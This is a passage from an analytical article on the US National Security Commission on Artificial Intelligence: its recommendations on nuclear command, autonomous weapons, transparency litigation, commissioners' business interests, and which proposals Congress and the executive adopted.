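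On civil liberties, the commissioners contrasted American values with China's use of AI for surveillance and repression, but they acknowledged that democracies also use AI to watch people. They asked agencies to report on the civil rights effects of new systems and major updates, and to give people harmed by a government decision involving AI a way to challenge it. They also proposed a task force to study whether existing rules were enough.

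The commissioners wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. They thought these declarations would help even though nobody could verify them, because a country that believes its rivals have kept humans in charge has less reason to automate its own launch decisions. They accepted that AI could help with early warning, for example by checking whether a sensor had raised a false alarm.

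Although the commissioners framed AI as a competition, they also wanted the United States to discuss military AI with Russia and China, because a malfunction or a misread signal could start a fight that neither side wanted. The United States already had a suitable forum with Russia. China had resisted creating one for nearly a decade, but Chinese experts had recently joined unofficial talks on the safety of military AI. The commissioners suggested an agreement on how autonomous military vehicles should behave near one another, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies. They also raised the possibility of giving Russia and China technology to prevent unauthorised use of autonomous weapons, and noted that in the 1970s the United States had shared a safeguard against the unauthorised arming of nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union.

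The commissioners paid much less attention to AI that might match or exceed people across most tasks. In the January 2021 draft, they wrote that breakthroughs towards more general AI were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", and that the country should not shy away from pursuing them. Progress since then has been far faster than they expected. The published version of that chapter, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, acknowledged that such systems could be dangerous and called for research on value alignment, or making an AI system's goals match human values. That was unusual for an official American body in 2021. But the passage was a brief part of a very long document, and the executive summary does not mention the subject.

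### The refusal to back a ban on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners wanted a treaty banning such weapons, and countries had been discussing them at the United Nations since 2014. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* opposed a ban for three reasons. Governments had not agreed on a definition of these weapons. Inspectors could not check compliance without reading the code inside other countries' weapons, which no government would allow. Finally, Russia and China would probably break the treaty while America and its allies kept it.

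They also argued that better targeting could save lives. One study they cited found that misidentified targets caused about half of the incidents in which American forces killed or injured civilians in Afghanistan. They insisted that a human must authorise an attack and answer for the result, but thought the weapon could carry out the later steps by itself.

According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, critics in the human rights and arms control communities reply that nobody can trust fully autonomous weapons to obey the laws of war. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* argues more specifically that such a weapon's behaviour is partly unpredictable because the person who launches it does not choose the particular target it strikes. The commissioners examined how this unpredictability could affect relations between armed powers, but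 said much less about how it could affect civilians.

The commissioners' safety chapter supports the critics. In it, they said that AI needed an entirely new type of testing, but in another chapter they said that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable autonomous weapons. The two claims are consistent only if the Pentagon develops the new tests before it fields the weapons.

The commissioners rejected a ban on autonomous weapons partly because nobody could verify compliance, but they supported promises to prevent machines from starting a nuclear war, which nobody could verify either. This also looks inconsistent, but the incentives differ. Hardly any government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so governments have little reason to break that promise. Many armed forces do want autonomous weapons, and a secret violation could help them win. That is a good reason to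 doubt a total ban, but a weaker objection to narrower rules, such as a ban on weapons designed to attack people. The commissioners left room for rules on specific types of weapon if compliance became verifiable, and recommended research on how to verify it.

### Secrecy and the courts

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington group that campaigns for privacy and open government, asked the Commission for its records and information about its meetings. When the Commission refused, the group sued in September 2019 under two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request documents from federal agencies. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires groups that advise the government to hold open meetings and publish their papers, with exceptions for classified material.

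In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the Commission, because Congress had set it up as an independent establishment in the executive branch and the act covers such establishments. In June 2020 he ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied as well, rejecting the government's argument that one body could not be both an agency and an advisory committee.

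In the preface to its final report, the Commission said it had been committed to transparency. It had held five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, answered more than two dozen requests for documents, released over 2,500 pages, and published more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. The Commission had good reasons to keep some briefings secret, but it had argued in court that it did not have to open its meetings or records to the public. By the first ruling, it had already received more than 200 briefings and settled its seven principles, so outsiders had more chance to comment on its proposals than on how it had defined the problem.

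### The commissioners' business interests

Many of the Commission's proposals would have sent public money to industries where its members worked or invested. For example, universities would need cloud computing for the proposed research infrastructure, and the Pentagon would buy more commercial software. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the Commission as "stacked with industry insiders" and notes that it called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending and closer ties with commercial suppliers.

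CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the Commission, and that he had not disclosed them publicly. CNBC found no indication that he had broken ethics rules or the law.

Defenders can reply that Congress wanted people who understood the technology, and in 2019 many of them worked for large companies. Schmidt and Work wrote that the business leaders were the members most frustrated by the government's slowness, because they knew large institutions could adopt AI. There were also some safeguards. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* says that Moore of Google and Horvitz of Microsoft abstained on two chapters, one about the Pentagon's digital foundations and the other about research funding, because of perceived conflicts of interest. These were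 probably the chapters that mattered most to companies selling cloud computing.

A commissioner who abstains from a final vote has still spent two years influencing what the commission studies. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of military technology who advised the AI Now Institute, wrote a critique of what she considered six unexamined premises in the final report. In *AI and National Security*, Hendrix interviewed her about the critique and the supposed arms race with China. Her criticism would apply even if no commissioner stood to gain financially, since people who have spent their careers building and buying AI are likely to assume that the government needs more of it.

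The conflict of interest matters most for the spending and purchasing proposals, which could directly benefit a commissioner's company or portfolio. It matters little for the advice about nuclear weapons or talks with China. It also does not show that the spending proposals were wrong, since the dependence on Taiwan for chips was real. But Congress was weighing requests for tens of billions of dollars, and it could have judged them better if the commissioners had published their holdings.

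## How much of the Commission's advice was adopted, and how much can be credited to it?

Congress adopted much of the Commission's advice on how the Pentagon should prepare for AI. Washington also subsidised chip factories and restricted exports to China, as the Commission had recommended. But research spending never came close to the Commission's target, and Congress did not set up the proposed university for government technologists or approve the proposed green cards for AI graduates. The Commission's claim to credit is strongest for the Pentagon measures, because their sponsors said they were carrying out its recommendations, and weaker for the chip policies, which industry groups, members of Congress and officials were already pursuing.

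| Proposal | Law or order | Date | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAIC to report to the Secretary of Defense | NDAA for fiscal year 2021 (deputy secretary instead) | January 2021 | The Pentagon merged the JAIC into a new office in 2022 |
| Shared computing for AI researchers | NDAA for fiscal year 2021 (task force) | January 2021 | A pilot began in January 2024 |
| Goals and training for an AI-ready Pentagon | NDAA for fiscal year 2022 | December 2021 | The last training deadline falls in December 2026 |
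| Subsidies for chip factories | NDAA for fiscal year 2021, then the CHIPS and Science Act | January 2021, August 2022 | The last year of new funding ended in September 2026 |
| Export controls on chipmaking machines | Commerce Department rules, which also cover AI chips | October 2022 | Still in force in June 2026, but looser for some AI chips |
| Human control of nuclear launches | National security memorandum and its framework | October 2024 | The American and Chinese presidents affirmed the principle in November 2024 |
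| $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026 | None | – | About $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025 |
| Digital Service Academy | None | – | Never created |
| Green card for every AI doctoral graduate | None | – | The House passed a similar measure in 2022, but it did not become law |

### Changes at the Pentagon

The Commission published its first proposals in March 2020, in time for that year's defence bill. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) recommended that the JAIC's director report directly to the Secretary of Defense, so that the Pentagon's top leaders would oversee its work on AI. At the time, the JAIC answered to the chief information officer. The NDAA for fiscal year 2021, which Congress enacted over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021, made the JAIC report to the deputy secretary instead and let it sign some contracts of its own.

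In 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC with several data and software offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also reported to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the department moved the office down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering. This reversed the 2021 change to the JAIC's reporting line, which had mostly matched the Commission's advice.

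After the final report came out, Bajraktari gave Defense Daily what proved to be a fairly accurate account of what would follow. He said the Commission would concentrate on the "low-hanging fruit" and on getting proposals into the next NDAA, and he hoped the White House and Congress would take up the "big moves".

Stefanik and Langevin offered 11 amendments to the NDAA based on the Commission's recommendations, and the Armed Services Committee adopted them by voice vote, according to a statement from Langevin on Vote Smart. One created a chief digital recruiting officer for the Pentagon. Another required the department's science strategy to cover the ethical use of technology. Stefanik said she wanted to ensure that the United States did not fall behind in "military readiness, the digital workforce, or economic competitiveness". Voice votes don't record how each member voted, so her sponsorship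 is the best evidence of her position on these proposals.

*Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*, by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists what remained in the final law. The Pentagon had to set goals for using AI, measure its progress towards them, and make it easier for its offices to hire commercial AI companies. It also had two years to start a course on new technology for senior leaders, and five years to make it compulsory for every general, admiral and senior civilian executive.

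Much of the rest was more tentative. Stefanik had asked about government data in 2020. The 2021 law authorised the Pentagon to study whether shared collections of it were feasible and to report on whether to start a pilot. This provision would probably count as a success in a tally of enacted recommendations, although it did not require the Pentagon to release any data.

Section 247 of the law put more pressure on the Pentagon by requiring it to tell Congress whether it would comply with each of the Commission's final recommendations that concerned it, with a plan if so and a justification if not. The yearly briefings also had to cover the funding for each activity, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*. The requirements lasted only for fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and did not cover recommendations to other departments.

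### The research resource and the White House office

The Commission shares credit for the proposed computing resource for researchers. It asked for a task force and a pilot in March 2020, and the NDAA for fiscal year 2021 created the task force. But Stanford HAI says in *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that it also helped shape the provision, which it calls a plan for a national research cloud. The National Science Foundation started the pilot in January 2024.

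The same act created a White House office to coordinate AI policy, which opened on 12 January 2021, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *National Defense Authorization Act Propels National Strategy on AI Development* (2021). Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two colleagues had proposed a coordinating office in May 2019, before the Commission had recommended anything. In a later statement to the Senate, Bajraktari named Heinrich among the senators who "led the charge" for the Commission's strategy. He was right that Congress had passed many of the Commission's recommendations, but some of the Commission's allies already had similar ideas.

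### Chip subsidies, from advice to money

America's share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from roughly 40% in 1990 to around 12% in 2020, according to CSIS's *The CHIPS for America Act*. The federal government knew about the problem before the Commission took it up. The White House had listed semiconductors in its research priorities in 2019, the American Institute of Physics reported. In March 2020 the commissioners wrote that numerous government studies had raised the issue and that officials had not adopted many of the studies' recommendations.

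The commissioners' own requests that month were modest. They asked for $50 million for a prototype that would package several AI chips together and for money to survey sites for a new factory, and they supported the Pentagon's request for nearly $600 million for its trusted chip programme. A factory for the government alone would have cost about $20 billion, so intelligence officials proposed sharing one with a company. The company would make the basic parts of each chip on its ordinary production lines. For sensitive chips, a secure line would then add the layers of wiring that determine what the chip does.

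In June 2020 members of both parties introduced the CHIPS for America Act, a much larger plan to subsidise commercial factories. SEMI (2020), a trade association for the chip supply chain, announced its support on 12 June and singled out the bill's investment tax credit. Early versions of the bill would have spent more than $10 billion over five years. The bill was introduced nine months before the Commission's final report. The Commission's March 2020 memo may have helped build support for it, but a bill of this size, with industry backing, was probably already being prepared.

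Congress authorised the subsidy programme in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021 but recommended no amount of money for it, so the Commerce Department could not pay for the programme it was permitted to run. Early in 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote to President Biden about the programme, and AIP reported that the programme's backers hoped for money from pandemic recovery or infrastructure bills. Senators from both parties were also working on a $110 billion technology bill that would include semiconductor research, according to Wccftech's *Semiconductor Industry Kicks off Lobbying Efforts, Seeks Billions*.

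When the Commission recommended its $35 billion for chips in March 2021, Congress had already authorised the programme and the industry was already asking for the money. The Senate passed the funding that June as part of a wider competitiveness bill. The House passed its own version, with $52 billion for chips, early in 2022, and Semiconductor Digest reported that leaders of the two chambers still had to reconcile their bills. In June of that year, 123 chief executives and senior managers signed a letter urging them to hurry, according to Electronics360's *CEOs call for Congress to pass CHIPS for America Act* (2022).

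Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, 19 months after the authorisation. It provided $52.7 billion, which the Senate Commerce Committee described as a way to quickly carry out the earlier NDAA's chip provisions.

The subsidies would probably have passed without the Commission. It did give Congress a national security argument from a body that both parties had helped appoint, and a proposed amount not far from the final one. That may have won over some members who disliked giving public money to profitable companies. But the Commission, the industry and the bill's sponsors all wanted much the same thing at the same time, so the law's passage cannot show which of them persuaded Congress.

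The programme is winding down. Fiscal year 2026 was the last for which the Commerce Department was due to receive the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. Companies that build chip factories can still claim a 35% tax credit, but only if they start construction before 31 December 2026.

### Export controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commission had put most of its emphasis on the machines, but the policy of restricting them also predated its advice. David Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute who favours tighter controls, told the Senate that Washington had been working with the Netherlands since 2019 to keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China. The Commission may have influenced policy through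 Jason Matheny, a commissioner who joined the White House staff in 2021 to work on technology and national security, but his move doesn't show that the final report changed anyone's mind.

The controls have since become less consistent. According to Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December it also approved sales of the more powerful H200, although China had received none by April 2026. Feith also reports that, after Beijing threatened to retaliate, the administration shelved a rule that would have extended restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

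A gap in the chip restrictions also opened by accident. In January 2025 the Biden administration folded its restrictions into a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule that May without formally replacing it. Feith argued that, as a result, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia were apparently able to buy Nvidia's best chips until the Commerce Department issued a clarification on 31 May 2026.

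The Commission had warned that controls on chipmaking machines would need allied support, and getting that support remains a problem. Japanese and Dutch suppliers still sell equipment, parts and servicing to China. By June 2026 senators had proposed bills to limit sales of the best AI chips, stop Chinese companies from renting such chips through the cloud, and press Japan and the Netherlands to match American rules.

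Feith still thinks the controls are working. He cited an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. But he also cited an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power. The controls seem to have made computing scarcer in China, but because of the smuggling, they give the United States a much smaller lead than the production figures suggest.

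### The 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. It directed agencies to use more AI for national security and to make sure that it was safe and trustworthy, a combination close to the Commission's own aims. A framework issued with it barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions about nuclear weapons. The following month Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Commission had asked for almost exactly this in 2021, but it was not the only source of the idea. The Pentagon had already stated the American commitment in its 2022 review of nuclear policy.

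The memorandum also went further than the Commission, whose safety advice had focused on the government's own AI. Biden asked the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to work with companies on testing their most powerful models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. By 2024 private companies were building the systems that worried officials most.

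### What stalled

The government missed the research spending target by the widest margin. Even double its 2025 spending would have been only about a fifth of the $32 billion that the Commission wanted for 2026. The Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) still described $32 billion a year as a goal to reach "as soon as possible". The group's members, Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich, were the same four senators whom Bajraktari had thanked by name. Schumer was then the majority leader, but his support was evidently not enough to get the money.

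The Commission did better with a smaller request. In a March 2020 memo, it asked Congress to double spending on non-defence AI research to $2 billion, from the $973 million that agencies had requested for fiscal year 2020. Spending eventually passed $2 billion. But a month before the memo, President Trump's budget had called for doubling it by 2022, so the increase is poor evidence of the Commission's influence.

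Congress did not create the Digital Service Academy, although the Commission's funding table listed only $40 million for it. Much of the March 2021 House hearing was about the shortage of technical staff and proposals such as the academy, according to Federal Budget IQ (2021). Congress instead took the less ambitious steps of formally establishing a community college for the Navy and Marine Corps that would teach AI among other subjects, and telling the government's personnel office to create or update job categories for software and data specialists. These changes are useful, but they do not give the government a new supply of trained graduates.

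The Commission's green card proposal came closer to adoption. Early in 2022 the House voted to exempt many foreigners with advanced science and technology degrees from the yearly limits, in a bill that also included chip funding. Negotiators dropped the exemption from the bill but kept the chip funding, and Congress has not adopted the proposal. Stefanik's work with Langevin on keeping technical talent in the country suggests that she shared the Commission's general aim.

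Biden also did not create the technology council that the Commission wanted the Vice President to lead. The White House AI office could coordinate plans, but it had no authority to settle disputes between departments over visas, chips and research money.

The route that Stefanik chose partly explains which of the Commission's recommendations were adopted. They did best where the people who had created the Commission also had the power to act on them. The armed services committees could put Pentagon reforms into a bill that they controlled and that passes every year. Research money depended on the appropriations committees, green cards on the committees that handle immigration, and the council on a president willing to give the Vice President a large new job.

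### How the record compares

Foreign policy scholar Jordan Tama studied 51 national security commissions. Commissions that did not follow a crisis generally had about 31% of their recommendations fully adopted, compared with about half for executive branch commissions created in response to one, according to a memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025). The AI Commission did not follow a crisis and had a very broad subject, so 31% is a reasonable benchmark.

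Nobody seems to publish a regular scorecard of how many of the Commission's recommendations have been adopted. One does exist for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same 2019 NDAA to study cyber defence. Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, judged that the government had fully implemented about 35% of the Solarium Commission's 82 original recommendations, down from 48% a year earlier. Governments can evidently undo a reform after it has been counted as implemented, much as the Pentagon later moved its AI office down the hierarchy.

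Even a carefully calculated percentage of recommendations adopted would be a poor measure of the AI Commission's importance. In March 2020 alone, the Commission recommended a course on AI for human resources staff and a new section on computational thinking in the military's aptitude test. Each would count as much as the recommended $32 billion for research. Pentagon reforms were numerous and mostly cheap, so a simple count would also tend to exaggerate the Commission's importance.

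### The successors

Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project four days after the Commission closed in October 2021. It is a think tank funded through his family's foundation, and it covers other technologies and the economy as well as AI. Bajraktari runs it, and much of the Commission's staff moved there with him. Its advisers have included Work and Mac Thornberry, the committee chairman who took Stefanik's amendment to the House floor in 2018.

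This arrangement kept an experienced team together but removed a check, because the federal laws on open records and meetings that bound the Commission do not apply to a private think tank. The think tank also advises without a mandate from Congress. In March 2025 it urged the new Trump administration to adopt a national strategy for robotics, and in April it held a summit on AI and biotechnology with the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology.

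Congress created the biotechnology commission through the NDAA for fiscal year 2022, three months after the AI Commission closed. Congress probably had the AI Commission in mind, but the evidence is circumstantial: the two bodies have similar names and legal origins, both deal with technological competition, and Schmidt is a member of the new one. An important difference is that sitting members of Congress serve on the biotechnology commission, as they did on the cyber commission. They include Senator Young, who is the chairman, and Ro Khanna, who questioned Stefanik's witnesses about Chinese spending in 2018.

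Having legislators on a commission seems to help get its advice adopted. The biotechnology commission's final report, published in April 2025, asked for at least $15 billion over five years. The same week, its congressional members introduced a bill to create a White House office for biotechnology. By September about half of the recommendations had become bills, and in December Congress enacted more than a dozen of them in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026.
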